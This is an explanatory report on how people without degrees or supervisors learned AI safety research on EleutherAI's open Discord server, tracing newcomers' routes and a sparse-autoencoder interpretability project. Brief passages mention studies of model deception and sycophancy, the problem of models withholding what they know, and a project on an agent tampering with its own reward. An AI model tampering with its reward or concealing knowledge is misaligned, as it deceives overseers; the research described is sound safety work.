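# Learning AI safety research in open Discord servers without a degree or a supervisor

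## What open research servers are, and what their newcomers lacked

An open research server is a group on the chat platform Discord that anyone may join, where people plan and discuss research projects in channels that every member can read. The main example in machine learning belongs to EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a hobby project and is now a non-profit research institute. Some people with no research degree and no supervisor have used its server to learn AI safety research by reading along, joining a project and taking criticism from whoever was present. Their subjects include alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Researchers more often learn from one experienced person over several years. How much of what that person teaches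 can a newcomer learn from a chat server?

### Discord and its servers

Discord opened in 2015 as a chat service for people who play video games, and its use has since spread well beyond them. According to Storyboard18's *Discord files confidentially for IPO* (2026), the company reported more than 200 million monthly users in December 2025. A Discord "server" is a shared space that anyone can create for free and divide into channels for different purposes. Text channels hold a running conversation that members can scroll back through, voice channels are for live conversation, and threads separate side discussions from the main one. People usually join through an invite link, so an organisation that posts a permanent link in public has in effect opened its server to everyone. According to Discord's setup guide, administrators can still reserve channels for particular members, so people who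 join an open server may not have access to all of it.

That last point separates EleutherAI from some groups that look similar. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) compare the group with BigScience, a language-model collaboration that worked in an invite-only Slack, and with LAION, which had a public Discord server but did much of its research in private threads and on a second, private server. EleutherAI had no formal membership, and all its channels were open to anyone who joined the server, except a few for administration and moderation. Some channels were for general discussion and others for single projects. Because members did almost everything in text, a newcomer could read how a project had gone from first suggestion to result, including the failed attempts. The paper likens this to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen. Its five authors are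 insiders writing about their own organisation, but readers can check their description of the server's layout by joining.

Until recently, people generally had to join a server to read such a channel. In October 2026, Discord announced in *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover* that some messages from public channels may appear in web search from mid-December. The change covers servers with at least 1,000 members whose administrators have listed them in Discord's directory, and administrators can opt out.

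The post *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* introduces a research server other than EleutherAI's. Its founder had noticed that many people applied to a single interpretability project and wanted to get the rest of them working on the field's open problems. One commenter asked whether the founder knew about EleutherAI's server.

### EleutherAI from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave access only to selected users. A few enthusiasts on someone else's Discord server began talking, half-jokingly, about building their own. One of them, Connor Leahy, still had access to many TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, from earlier work on GPT-2. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded a separate server, first called LibreAI and later EleutherAI. EleutherAI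 wrote in its first-year retrospective that the group had not expected to get very far.

EleutherAI released The Pile, a training dataset of about 800 gigabytes, around the start of 2021. The language models GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B followed between March 2021 and February 2022. Phang and colleagues write that each was the largest publicly available English model of its type on release, apart from an earlier, larger model that performed badly. They describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. Alignment was a concern from the start, and the server had a section for technical discussion of it and reading groups for beginners.

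Then the server nearly emptied. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an alignment organisation. Gao went to OpenAI, and Stability AI hired most of the members who knew how to build image generators. Between April and July 2022, the remaining members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. EleutherAI's second retrospective, the source for this account, says it is hard to keep people when you are teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and asking them to work for free. This is some evidence that people learned valuable skills there, but it is weaker than it seems, because several of those who left had arrived as capable programmers and nobody measured their skills beforehand.

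Stella Biderman, a mathematician who had joined EleutherAI in its first summer, spent mid-2022 planning a reorganisation, and in early 2023 the group incorporated as a non-profit institute. It announced then that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time and that the server would stay open. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave and Canva among the funders.

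By late 2026 EleutherAI counted 15 full- and part-time staff, about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and over 200 papers. It divides its work into open-source AI, the science of how models learn, and safety, which includes safeguards for openly released models and studies of deception and sycophancy. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* also reports more than 200 monthly active members in over thirty countries and more than a million dollars passed on to community projects. These are the institute's own figures.

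Its attitude to learners has also changed. An early version of the website, which described EleutherAI as a "grassroots collection of researchers", welcomed contributors of all backgrounds. The current one asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe", and the *Eleuther FAQ* sends beginners to friendlier servers while encouraging them to browse EleutherAI's. Anyone may still come in and read, but they may not find anyone to teach them.

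### No degree, no supervisor, no selection

A person learning research on an open server may have no degree, may have no supervisor, and may not have been selected by anyone. Some learners meet only one or two of these conditions, though it is easy to treat all three as one.

Jason Phang, first author of the 2022 paper, was a doctoral student at New York University when he took part, so he probably already had a supervisor. He wrote in 2021 that the server gave him "a replacement for the water cooler conversations", meaning colleagues to talk to.

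Someone without a degree can get into a fellowship and have a mentor from the first week, but they must first be selected. MATS, which pairs newer AI safety researchers with established ones, had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 and put applicants through several stages of admission. In the post *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model) welcomes applicants of every background and says past scholars have included undergraduates with no experience of the field. Only about the top 32 applicants would reach even the five-week online exploration phase. EleutherAI's own summer programme takes people with no research experience, but it too selects its participants and gives them mentors.

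Eric Hallahan came closer to meeting all three conditions. He was an undergraduate who started as a lurker, reading without posting, because he thought "it cannot hurt to stick around". A little over five months later, without going through any admission process, he had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX, was writing papers and maintained a website for the group.

The term "no degree" needs care because it can include people with research experience. Phang and colleagues use the phrase "non-traditional backgrounds", which covers software engineers and researchers from other sciences as well as complete beginners. A credential is a degree, post or publication record that others accept as proof of research ability. A scientist from another field may have no credential in machine learning but know a great deal about how to do research, so that person's success on a server is poor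 evidence of what a beginner can learn there.

Selection also makes a program's results harder to interpret. If a fellowship admits a small share of its applicants and they go on to do well, the results alone can't show whether the mentors taught them well or the admissions committee chose well. An open server admits anyone, but selection still happens inside it, because project leaders recruit the collaborators they want and most of the rest depends on who persists. Horace He, another member, remarked in 2021 that many people came in and offered to help, and that those who stuck around had nothing in common but an interest in pushing AI research forward. He meant this as praise for the server's openness, but he was also describing a filter, since not everyone who offered to help stayed.

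### What a supervisor supplies

A supervisor is an experienced researcher, such as a doctoral advisor, with an ongoing duty to guide a particular learner. A newcomer without one has to find elsewhere each kind of help a good supervisor provides.

A newcomer first needs a problem that is small enough to finish, still unsolved, and worth the months it will take. Beginners are bad at judging all three, but a supervisor can hand them one. In a project listing from EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, for example, the mentor names the result to replicate, the small model to use, the measurements to compare and the blog post to write at the end.

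The supervisor then criticizes the work week after week, remembering last month's version. From this criticism the student learns standards, such as how many repeat runs make a result believable, or which comparison a reviewer is sure to ask for. The supervisor also has money, data and computing time, and knows people the student would otherwise have no introduction to. At the end, the student gets a reference letter from someone who has watched them work for years and whose name means something to the reader.

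A server can provide a fair amount of this. Open questions come up in the channels every day. Members can also get peer critique, which is comment on an idea, result or draft from participants who have no formal authority over its author. This critique may come from more people, with more kinds of expertise, than one supervisor could bring together. Members with a well-defined project could ask for a share of EleutherAI's computing resources. A public record of code and discussion can partly replace a reference letter if an employer is willing to read it.

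A supervisor's duty to the student is harder to replace. Nobody on a server is obliged to read a stranger's draft, or to notice that he has spent six weeks on something that will not work and tell him to stop. Phang and colleagues report that even volunteers who had taken on work for a project often drifted away, delivered late or did not deliver at all. In its account of how the summer programme started, EleutherAI recalls an influx of people who were willing to contribute but often had no research experience, and for whom the server had no onboarding. Such people learned research without an assigned supervisor, from many people who each helped occasionally, which this report calls mentor-light learning.

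### Taste, tacit knowledge and the edge of the group

Some of what a supervisor passes on is hard to list, such as research taste, the ability to judge before the results are in which problems and approaches will be worth the work. For example, when EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B, it set out to keep every checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one stage of its training, and promised the partly trained versions to anyone who asked. By the time of the second retrospective, it had received no serious requests. This suggested there was no demand for such models, but Biderman had meanwhile spent close to a year on Pythia, a suite of models of many sizes built for studying how models change during training. EleutherAI released Pythia in December 2022 and reports that two papers had cited it within a week. One good choice could be luck, so taste shows only over a series of choices, which makes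 it slow to acquire and hard to measure.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can use and show but have not fully written down. Testing a language model takes some of this knowledge, even when the test is a multiple-choice exam. There is more than one way to determine which answer the model chose. One can compare the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D, or the probabilities it assigns to the full text of each answer. On a widely used exam called MMLU, EleutherAI's members found that switching from letters to full answers raised scores by about as much as growing a model from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. They published that finding, but the habit behind it is still tacit. Someone with this habit sees a surprising score and suspects the scoring before believing anything about the model, and has a sense of where to look first. People tend to learn this by working beside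 someone who already does it.

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described how such learning can happen without much formal teaching. In 1991 they introduced the term "legitimate peripheral participation" for learning by doing small, real tasks at the edge of a working group and moving towards its centre. "Legitimate" means that the group accepts the newcomer as having a reason to be there. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found EleutherAI through a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and processing data. The work was dull but the project needed it, and he wrote that it taught him how much grind lies behind a published paper. His name is on the papers for both the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B.

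Golding's case also shows a limit of reading along. Lurkers see how experienced people argue and what they dismiss, which is more than most outsiders ever see of research. But participation in Lave and Wenger's sense requires a task, and on a server where learners are asked mainly to observe, they don't get the work that would make them fuller participants.

### The kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence on whether all this adds up to research training comes from people with a stake in the answer. The server's records and members' recollections show how particular people got involved. For some projects, one can follow the work from a message in a channel to a published paper and see who did what, though projects abandoned early leave fewer records. Programmes publish counts of applicants, participants and papers. Studies of newcomers to open-source software and crowd research, who face some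 of the same obstacles, provide less direct evidence, as do studies of supervisors and their students. Recorded failures are also valuable because participants have less reason to publicise them.

Neither Phang and colleagues nor EleutherAI's retrospectives track everyone who joined a server in a given month, including those who read for a week and left, to find out what became of them some years later. Deciding whom to count would take some work, since the servers have no formal membership. Without such a study, there is a risk of survivorship bias, the error of judging a route only by those who completed it. Phang and colleagues write, for instance, that they have seen people with minimal computer science and no research knowledge become core contributors or project leaders "within a matter of weeks". They call the observation anecdotal and don't say how many people with the same background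 arrived over the same period and never got that far.

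## How newcomers joined: the server's records and members' accounts

In its early years EleutherAI had no application form and no course of study. Newcomers who stayed usually read for a while, asked questions, did a small job and then joined a project. Some later started their own. Phang and colleagues don't describe how people progressed, so this order is inferred from their description of how projects grew and from what members wrote about themselves. Nobody had to follow it, and some people skipped most of the steps.

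### Reading along

In 2020 a newcomer to EleutherAI could open a shared document, *Onboarding*, and read what was going wrong. The first priority it listed was that the group's own versions of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, had a higher loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than they should have. Phil Wang, a programmer who posted as Lucidrains, had re-encoded the data and run into the same problem, so the data probably wasn't the cause. Next the group was having the models generate text, in case the loss figure itself was wrong.

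Readers of this document could watch people search for the fault by ruling out one explanation at a time, a search that a finished paper reporting the loss would leave out. They could also see how unsure those people were. The organisers admitted to being "slightly out of our depth" with Mesh TensorFlow, the badly documented library they used to spread a model across many chips, and they had written only a question mark next to one proposed design for the model. The model's code was then in a private repository, so newcomers could follow the argument about the fault but couldn't look for it themselves.

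While GPT-NeoX-20B was training in late 2021, the team left its progress charts public without announcing them, to see who would notice. As far as EleutherAI could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

Nobody criticised people who only read or asked anything of them. Several active members started this way. Charles Foster, who said he was an R&D scientist, lurked in the early days, and Eric Hallahan did so later. Shivanshu Purohit heard about the group in August 2020, during a paper discussion on another Discord server, and wondered how volunteers could hope to replicate GPT-3. He watched for a while, and the members' combined knowledge persuaded him that they might manage it.

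Reading along works only while somebody is doing research in the channels. During the lull of 2022, the remaining members mostly worked on projects run by other organisations, so there was less to see on the server and less reason to visit. To make research visible there again, Stella Biderman opened a channel for Pythia, her suite of models for studying training, and persuaded two other researchers, Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, to run projects on the server. Activity recovered, and the Pythia channel grew so crowded that the organisers gave interpretability its own section. In its account of this period, EleutherAI says that being around people who did research was a major draw even for members who joined no project.

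### What a written record adds

EleutherAI's members could search their past informal conversations, which in most laboratories go unrecorded. Phang and colleagues point out that people on opposite sides of the world could also take part in one discussion without being awake at the same time. Beginners can look up a term before revealing that they don't know it, return to an argument once they have learned enough to follow it, and check whether someone has already tried their idea.

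The record also contained things that papers leave out. Phang and colleagues say the server's joking tone, which they attribute partly to Discord's origins in gaming, made researchers comfortable posting implementation details, half-supported conjectures and negative results. Negative results matter a great deal to learners, because someone who reads only published papers sees mostly ideas that worked and overestimates how often ideas do. Students without a supervisor to ask about abandoned ideas need to find those failures written down somewhere.

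In 2021, members of the server's #art channel were generating pictures with the help of CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a description. One of them, jbuster, remarked that since adding "3d render" to a description worked so well, "unreal engine", the name of software for making video games, would probably look great. It did, and the trick spread. EleutherAI's explanation is that CLIP had learned from images on the web, where the captions of many very detailed pictures mention the software. Anyone reading the channel could see jbuster's conjecture before the result. Research taste matters at this point because the person guessing has to decide what is worth trying without knowing how it will turn out.

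In principle, a learner could practice with such an archive by reading a proposal, predicting what will happen, and then scrolling down to find out. No member describes doing this in the published accounts.

A chat log is also hard to learn from. People post hunches more readily than the reasons behind them, so a beginner has little to go on in telling good hunches from bad ones, apart from which ones other members answered. Because the server had only a few general channels, conversations overlapped. Phang and colleagues concede that this could be chaotic, though they think it also spread ideas between projects. People also can't search for a concept whose name they don't know. The record was probably most useful to readers who already partly understood it.

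### Asking questions

EleutherAI's early website told newcomers whom to ask. In its *FAQ*, parts of which date from October 2020, the organisers explained that each project had a leader and core contributors, and that anyone who wanted to take part should speak to them first. Some core contributors' usernames appeared in purple or green, so newcomers could tell when one of them was answering. *Get Involved*, another page on the site, gave the Discord names of four organisers and recommended the #research channel for general questions. The later *Eleuther FAQ* advises newcomers to look around first, read the rules, and then introduce themselves or message the leader of a project that interests them.

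In return, the organisers expected people to have studied the basics beforehand. They refused to explain what a transformer is (the design behind most current language models) and sent people with introductory questions to other servers. Beginners were welcome to join discussions of subjects they already knew about.

Answers came from whoever was online and felt like replying. That could include the many members who, Phang and colleagues note, never joined a project but still came to the channels to share what they knew. A supervisor gives one answer and knows what the learner understood last week, whereas people on the server might give two answers that disagreed. Conflicting answers can be useful because they show the learner that the matter is unsettled, but the learner then has to judge between them. Sometimes nobody might reply, and the learner would have to work out whether the question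 was too basic, too vague or badly timed.

### Doing a small job

EleutherAI grouped the tasks it needed help with by skill. Data work involved finding text on the internet, scraping and cleaning it, and writing scripts to load it. Other tasks were tidying up and documenting software and, occasionally, working on the website. Linguists, biologists and mathematicians each had a short entry that listed whom to contact.

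The 2020 onboarding document set out what a contribution to the Pile, the group's training dataset, should look like. Contributors had to decide what counted as one document. In chat logs, for instance, a document was a whole channel rather than one day's messages, because the division into days was artificial. Any collection from 100 megabytes to 100 gigabytes was useful, and bigger ones were more useful. Contributors were to package their code so that a single command would rebuild the data with as little human intervention as possible. They could check most of this themselves before showing anyone their work. The routine work of packaging code also introduced them to the research standard that other people should be able to reproduce a result.

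Laurence Golding, a web developer, spent his first month scraping and processing data. He came to appreciate how laborious the work was, and he also wrote that machine-learning methods often don't generalise well to different datasets. Courses teach this too, but someone who has just done a month of that work is in a good position to see why.

Other members got in by offering a skill that the researchers lacked or disliked using. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer and interface designer, had expected the server to be only a fun place to discuss new developments. But machine-learning engineers need JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and despise it, which gave him what he called his "entry ticket". Wes Brown had picked up high-performance computing and networking over the years. He helped with the network that linked the processors training GPT-NeoX-20B, and wrote that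 working with EleutherAI led him to change careers and go into machine-learning infrastructure.

In these exchanges, the project got work that its researchers couldn't or wouldn't do, and the newcomer got to work alongside them. But a person can build a good web interface for a research group without learning how the group chooses its questions, and neither Prester nor Brown claims to have learned that.

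Beginners had a harder time getting started. Around 2021, when EleutherAI was at its most informal and welcoming, it said on its website that it most needed people who were already competent at building deep-learning systems. It apologised that few projects were accessible to beginners and admitted to having "many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks". A learner who wanted a small real task could easily have failed to get one.

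Mohammad Aflah Khan found his first task outside Discord. He saw a tweet announcing Pythia and used the models in a research project of his own, which never reached a firm conclusion. He then looked at the code on GitHub, where he found a request for help measuring bias in the models. After that first contribution, he found that researchers whose papers he admired were "just hanging out" on the server, so he started helping with other projects. EleutherAI published this account in September 2023, when Khan was in the final year of a computer science degree in Delhi. He had joined a university research laboratory in his second semester and learned about hate speech and bias there, so he already had experience with the subject of his first task.

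### Joining and leading projects

A new project usually started from a new paper or a question raised by an existing project. According to Phang and colleagues, one member would often run the first experiments alone, then recruit collaborators if the results attracted interest. Once the project had a clear enough scope, its members could ask for a share of EleutherAI's processors. The project might also get its own channel. Would-be leaders therefore needed some early results, a plan, and the ability to persuade strangers to help, but Phang and colleagues don't list a credential among the requirements.

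At this stage the work received serious criticism. Collaborators saw it as it progressed, and other members read updates in the channel and sometimes helped with a fault. If the work became a paper, conference or journal reviewers assessed it last. Phang and colleagues compare this process to open-source software and its saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, its blog post wrongly said that the model did worse on standard tests than a smaller one with 13 billion parameters. The code that merged the separately stored pieces of the model contained a bug that hurt its performance, and nobody caught it before the announcement. The team used the unmerged model for the numbers in the paper, but EleutherAI reports that people still occasionally asked why the results were so disappointing. Closed laboratories publish mistakes too, so the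 episode doesn't prove that open criticism works badly. It does show that having many potential critics is different from having one who has agreed to check the numbers before publication.

Phang and colleagues also argue that quick experiments improved the discussion, because members talked more seriously about an idea when they knew that somebody might test it soon. If so, a newcomer could see many ideas succeed or fail in a few months, whereas a doctoral student may wait most of a year to learn whether one idea works. That should help people develop taste. But quick experimentation favours ideas that members can test with the computers available, and a learner could come to undervalue slower projects such as Pythia, which took Biderman close to a year.

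The members who got this far arrived by different routes. Hallahan liked to think of his involvement as an accident. Hailey Schoelkopf met EleutherAI's members through BigScience, the invite-only language-model collaboration, where some of them were working in 2022. Schoelkopf and Purohit then did much of the work to release Pythia that December. Schoelkopf also comes closer than any other member to describing research taste, writing that people at EleutherAI were united by an understanding of what defines "good, lasting research" and had been willing to share what they knew. But Schoelkopf doesn't describe coming to share that understanding, or say how much of it came from BigScience or earlier training. Hallahan, Schoelkopf, Purohit and Khan are four of the Pythia paper's thirteen authors. The paper appeared in 2023.

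Wang and another member, Eric Alcaide, began a replication of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in early January 2021. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists as well as programmers, and by June the group was large enough to need its own server. Louis Castricato ran a project in one channel before founding CarperAI, a laboratory within EleutherAI that soon had 13 full-time members and more than 40 volunteers. Nora Belrose joined after a friend mentioned the work in the Pythia channel, and she was soon running several interpretability projects with EleutherAI's computers and volunteers.

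Anyone could read the channels, but every later stage depended on someone else deciding to answer, accept the work, join in or grant computing time. EleutherAI seems to have come to much the same view. It says in its current account of its community work that releasing models, data and code is not enough, and that researchers also need computing power, mentorship and the chance to lead their own work.

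### How members learned about safety

Accounts differ on how central safety was to EleutherAI at first. In its first retrospective, the group wrote that safety research had always been a primary motivation. Huebner (2023), in *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI*, recalls that many core members thought alignment was important, but it wasn't the group's main focus and they mostly discussed it while working on other things. Both accounts can be true, since the founders could have been motivated by safety research while spending their time building language models. As a result, newcomers encountered alignment more often in conversation than in the tasks on offer.

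Purohit had not thought about AI safety before he joined. He wrote in 2021 that he had started to focus on it because of the group's general interest in alignment, and had come to see the dangers of a superhuman intelligence as real. He doesn't mention a course, and seems to have picked the subject up from people who talked about it constantly. Servers work well for this kind of learning, but newcomers can also pick up opinions without hearing the best case against them. Purohit's account describes coming to share a concern, but not learning to do research on it.

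The single alignment channel grew into many, on different parts of the subject, including one for beginners. The discussions ranged from interpretability to logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. One message that EleutherAI reprinted gives an idea of the level. It concerned utility functions, which give a number to how much an agent values each outcome. If those numbers can grow without limit, then the expected value of an uncertain choice may be infinite or undefined, and the agent has no way to choose. The member proposed rescaling the numbers separately in each possible world. For a finite case, suppose that x is the amount of the thing the agent wants that a policy would produce in a given world, and that min and max are the least and most that any policy could produce there. The policy's score in that world is then

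(x − min) / (max − min)

so the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The agent multiplies each world's score by that world's probability, adds up the results and picks the policy with the highest total. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, the total can't run off to infinity. The member added, "I haven't proved it".

A supervisor would probably object that the rescaling gives equal weight to two equally probable worlds, one where the agent's choice makes a tiny difference and one where it makes an enormous difference, because both run from 0 to 1. EleutherAI reprinted the message without any replies, which would have taught someone learning research more than the message itself. Readers can see how freely members shared unfinished ideas, but not whether anyone raised this problem.

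The reading groups were more organised. In one, newer members worked through a modified version of a curriculum by Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, which introduces the main problems and proposals in the field. The interpretability group looked for the latest papers and invited their authors to present them. People with no connections could then question a researcher about a new paper, as students at a well-connected university can when speakers visit.

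Reading groups were among the few things EleutherAI's members did by voice, so people who missed a session could not scroll back through it. On another server, the organisers of the *mechanistic interpretability reading group* had members vote each week on a shortlist of four or five papers, met online for about an hour, and sometimes invited an author to answer questions. After about five months they had begun recording some sessions and publishing transcripts, which partly solved the problem of missed sessions.

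Some EleutherAI members won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its training gives it an incentive not to. This is the best outside evidence of the quality of the server's discussions, since the judges had no stake in its reputation. But EleutherAI doesn't say who the winners were or what they knew when they joined, and it gives no attendance figures for the reading groups. Many of its alignment researchers left for Conjecture and OpenAI in 2022. The discussions and reading groups continued, but by its own account the organisation was poorly placed to do alignment research outside interpretability. People could still learn what the open problems were, but there were fewer researchers to show them how to work on one.

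### Could a beginner lead a project within weeks?

The boldest claim about learning on the server is still from Phang and colleagues, who report anecdotally that some near-beginners became core contributors or project leaders within weeks. They name nobody, but the accounts members wrote about themselves, under their own names or pseudonyms, allow a rough check. None of these members clearly fits that description.

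Golding and Prester were already programmers when they arrived. Hallahan was closer to a beginner, since he was an undergraduate and doesn't mention any earlier research. He describes a little over five months of growing involvement and says he assisted with GPT-NeoX, but doesn't say he led it. Purohit, who signed himself "ML Engineer", was looking back over most of a year. Schoelkopf came from another research collaboration and Khan from a university laboratory. A member posting as Gabriel Syme claimed to be a novice and was delighted to be able to talk to experts directly, but didn't mention leading anything. Orz, who gives no dates, joined while looking for an open-source programming assistant and moved from older text-processing methods to "state-of-the-art research" with guidance from other members.

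The claim could still be true of people who never wrote about themselves. It also covers both becoming a core contributor to a software project and leading a research project, which are quite different achievements. A capable, determined person might well do the first in a few weeks, particularly if few others wanted the work. Leading a research project means choosing the question and recognising when the answer is wrong, and a few weeks is hardly long enough to find out whether someone can do that. Phang and colleagues don't say which they mostly saw, or how the projects turned out.

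Some of the people newcomers learned from had academic training. Three of the paper's five authors list a university affiliation alongside EleutherAI: Phang at New York University, Herbie Bradley at Cambridge and Castricato at Brown. Biderman was a mathematician. EleutherAI's *Naomi Saphra* describes a contributor who had a doctorate, had completed a postdoc at New York University and held a research fellowship at Harvard, and who was studying how language models memorise their training data. When such people commented on a newcomer's draft, they could draw on standards they had learned from their own supervisors. So where newcomers succeeded, their success shows at most that people with conventional training can pass some of it on in a public channel without taking anyone on as a student, not that a group of beginners could teach one another research.

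### The rule that learners should observe

EleutherAI now asks learners to "primarily observe", and it made a similar request in its early *FAQ*, where it called itself a research server rather than an educational one and invited beginners to lurk. In the same document, it welcomed contributors of every experience level and told them there was lots to do. A newcomer in 2020 could reasonably have followed either message, and those who followed the second were more likely to be mentioned in a retrospective.

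The invitation to join in is now much less prominent. EleutherAI sends people with little research experience towards its summer programme. On the server itself, EleutherAI says it doesn't strongly differentiate between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions, so someone who arrives with research skills can still work alongside the staff. Beginners are welcome to read but need to find a first task some other way. Khan's route through GitHub is one possibility, though he already knew how to do the job when he saw it.

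### Whose accounts these are

The two retrospectives and the website's series of contributor profiles contain reflections from nineteen people and one project team. EleutherAI lists only two people in the profile series, Khan and Saphra. A commenter on *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* put EleutherAI's membership at over 22,000. Most of those members probably visited once or twice and didn't intend to become researchers, so nineteen out of 22,000 is not a success rate. But some of the others must have wanted to learn and given up, and nobody asked them why.

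EleutherAI chose which members to ask for anniversary posts and for profiles on its own website. People writing for such an occasion are grateful and tend to be funny, and they have little reason to mention times when nobody answered them. Their accounts are more reliable about how they got involved. Golding had no obvious motive to invent a Reddit post or a month of data processing, and several of these people are listed as authors on papers, which confirms that they contributed. It is much harder to tell what the server taught them, because most wrote little about what they could do before they joined.

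A researcher could check members' memories against the messages, but it would be slow. EleutherAI considered adding Discord logs to the Pile and decided against it, because members might not expect or want their conversations in a public dataset and because collecting the logs would probably break Discord's terms of service. Following a few hundred newcomers through the channels would raise the same objections.

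The members barely mention criticism in the stories they chose to tell. Foster says that iron sharpens iron, and others praise the debates and the willingness to share knowledge. But none of the nineteen describes a specific comment that changed their work, or a bad idea that someone talked them out of.

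## Three safety projects traced from channel to outcome

Members say little about criticism in their recollections, but three of EleutherAI's safety projects left drafts, public comments and acknowledgements that preserve some of it. Two became research papers in 2023, one on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal numbers into more meaningful parts, and the other on the tuned lens, which estimates what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. The third, Alignment-Minetest, set out to study how an AI agent might tamper with its own reward. Its members built the software and trained an agent, but they don't appear to have published any experiment on tampering.

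### An unfinished idea from Conjecture

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from one layer to the next. Researchers want to know what each number stands for, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features, such as "this is a legal term", than it has numbers, so it gives each feature its own combination of many numbers, called a direction. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

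The method for finding these directions came from Leahy and Black's alignment organisation, Conjecture. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made artificial activations by mixing features they had chosen themselves, so they knew which features were in them. They then trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from as few parts as possible. To their slight surprise, it recovered the original features. The results on a real language model looked different enough to need more experiments, but the three researchers published anyway so that others could start building on the work. Their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, cover further work from January and February 2023.

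Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham accepted the invitation. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they repeated the artificial-data experiment and released code that anyone could use. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* they thank Sharkey for answering questions and say that Adam Shai and Anthropic's Trenton Bricken had also replicated the result. They planned next to repeat Conjecture's work on small language models, test whether the directions were easier to interpret than single neurons, and try larger models. They did all three within about four months.

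This was a good project to choose because the result was recent, took few resources to check, and had no released code. Several other people had also chosen it at about the same time, and the plan's first step repeated work that Conjecture had already done. Riggs and Cunningham showed judgement in seeing that the idea was worth their time, but they didn't have to find it themselves.

### A comment that changed the work

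About two weeks later, they reported on a small language model they had trained for nine hours on four graphics cards. In the post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they invited readers to follow the research and perhaps contribute in "our EleutherAI thread", and thanked Robert Huben for extensive comments.

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary, the set of directions it can use, and a penalty for using too many of them at once. Conjecture had found that larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties, so researchers would have to tune both settings together. One of Huben's contributions was a diagram that helped explain this pattern, showing that the best results had an almost constant ratio of penalty to dictionary size. The pattern arose because the code divided the penalty by the dictionary's size. Once the team removed that division, one penalty worked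 for a wide range of sizes.

Huben also ran a simulation to check the comparisons between dictionaries. Many features in one dictionary had only a weak match in a larger one, and he showed that random directions would match about as well. By September he was an author of the paper.

Huben's peer criticism improved the results, though he had no apparent authority over the project. It is unclear from the post where he commented, and it may have been in the Discord thread, on the draft or in private messages.

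The team also asked readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for a language model to score how interpretable hundreds of their features were, at about 20 cents a query. OpenAI later gave them credits through a programme for outside researchers.

### What the paper did and found

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) came out in 2023. Aidan Ewart had joined by then, and he, Cunningham and Riggs contributed equally. The other authors are Huben and Sharkey. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024.

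For each list of activations x, the autoencoder calculates a list of feature strengths c, none of them negative. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the directions to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number α that the researchers choose. For example, a reconstruction that uses two features with strengths 3 and 1 has a penalty of 4α. If α is too small, the network uses many features at once and they may have no clear meaning, while if α is too large, it uses very few and reconstructs badly. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

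The team studied two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using text from the Pile. A training run took less than an hour on one processor, which volunteers could afford. The models' training data was also public.

GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between these predictions and its actual activity. In the early layers of the smaller model, features scored much better on average than single neurons, random directions or directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. The paper also lists the first five features from one layer in their arbitrary order, which guards against cherry-picking. A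 feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, but one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning the description didn't help predict where the feature was active.

Other experiments changed the model's activations. Removing a feature that was active on certain apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. The team also studied sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model must supply the other person's name. They could push the model towards a different name by changing fewer features than a standard statistical method required.

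The reconstructions lost much of the information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The method also worked less well on some parts of the network, where many features were never active. An appendix describes a failed attempt to connect features in neighbouring layers through the model's weights.

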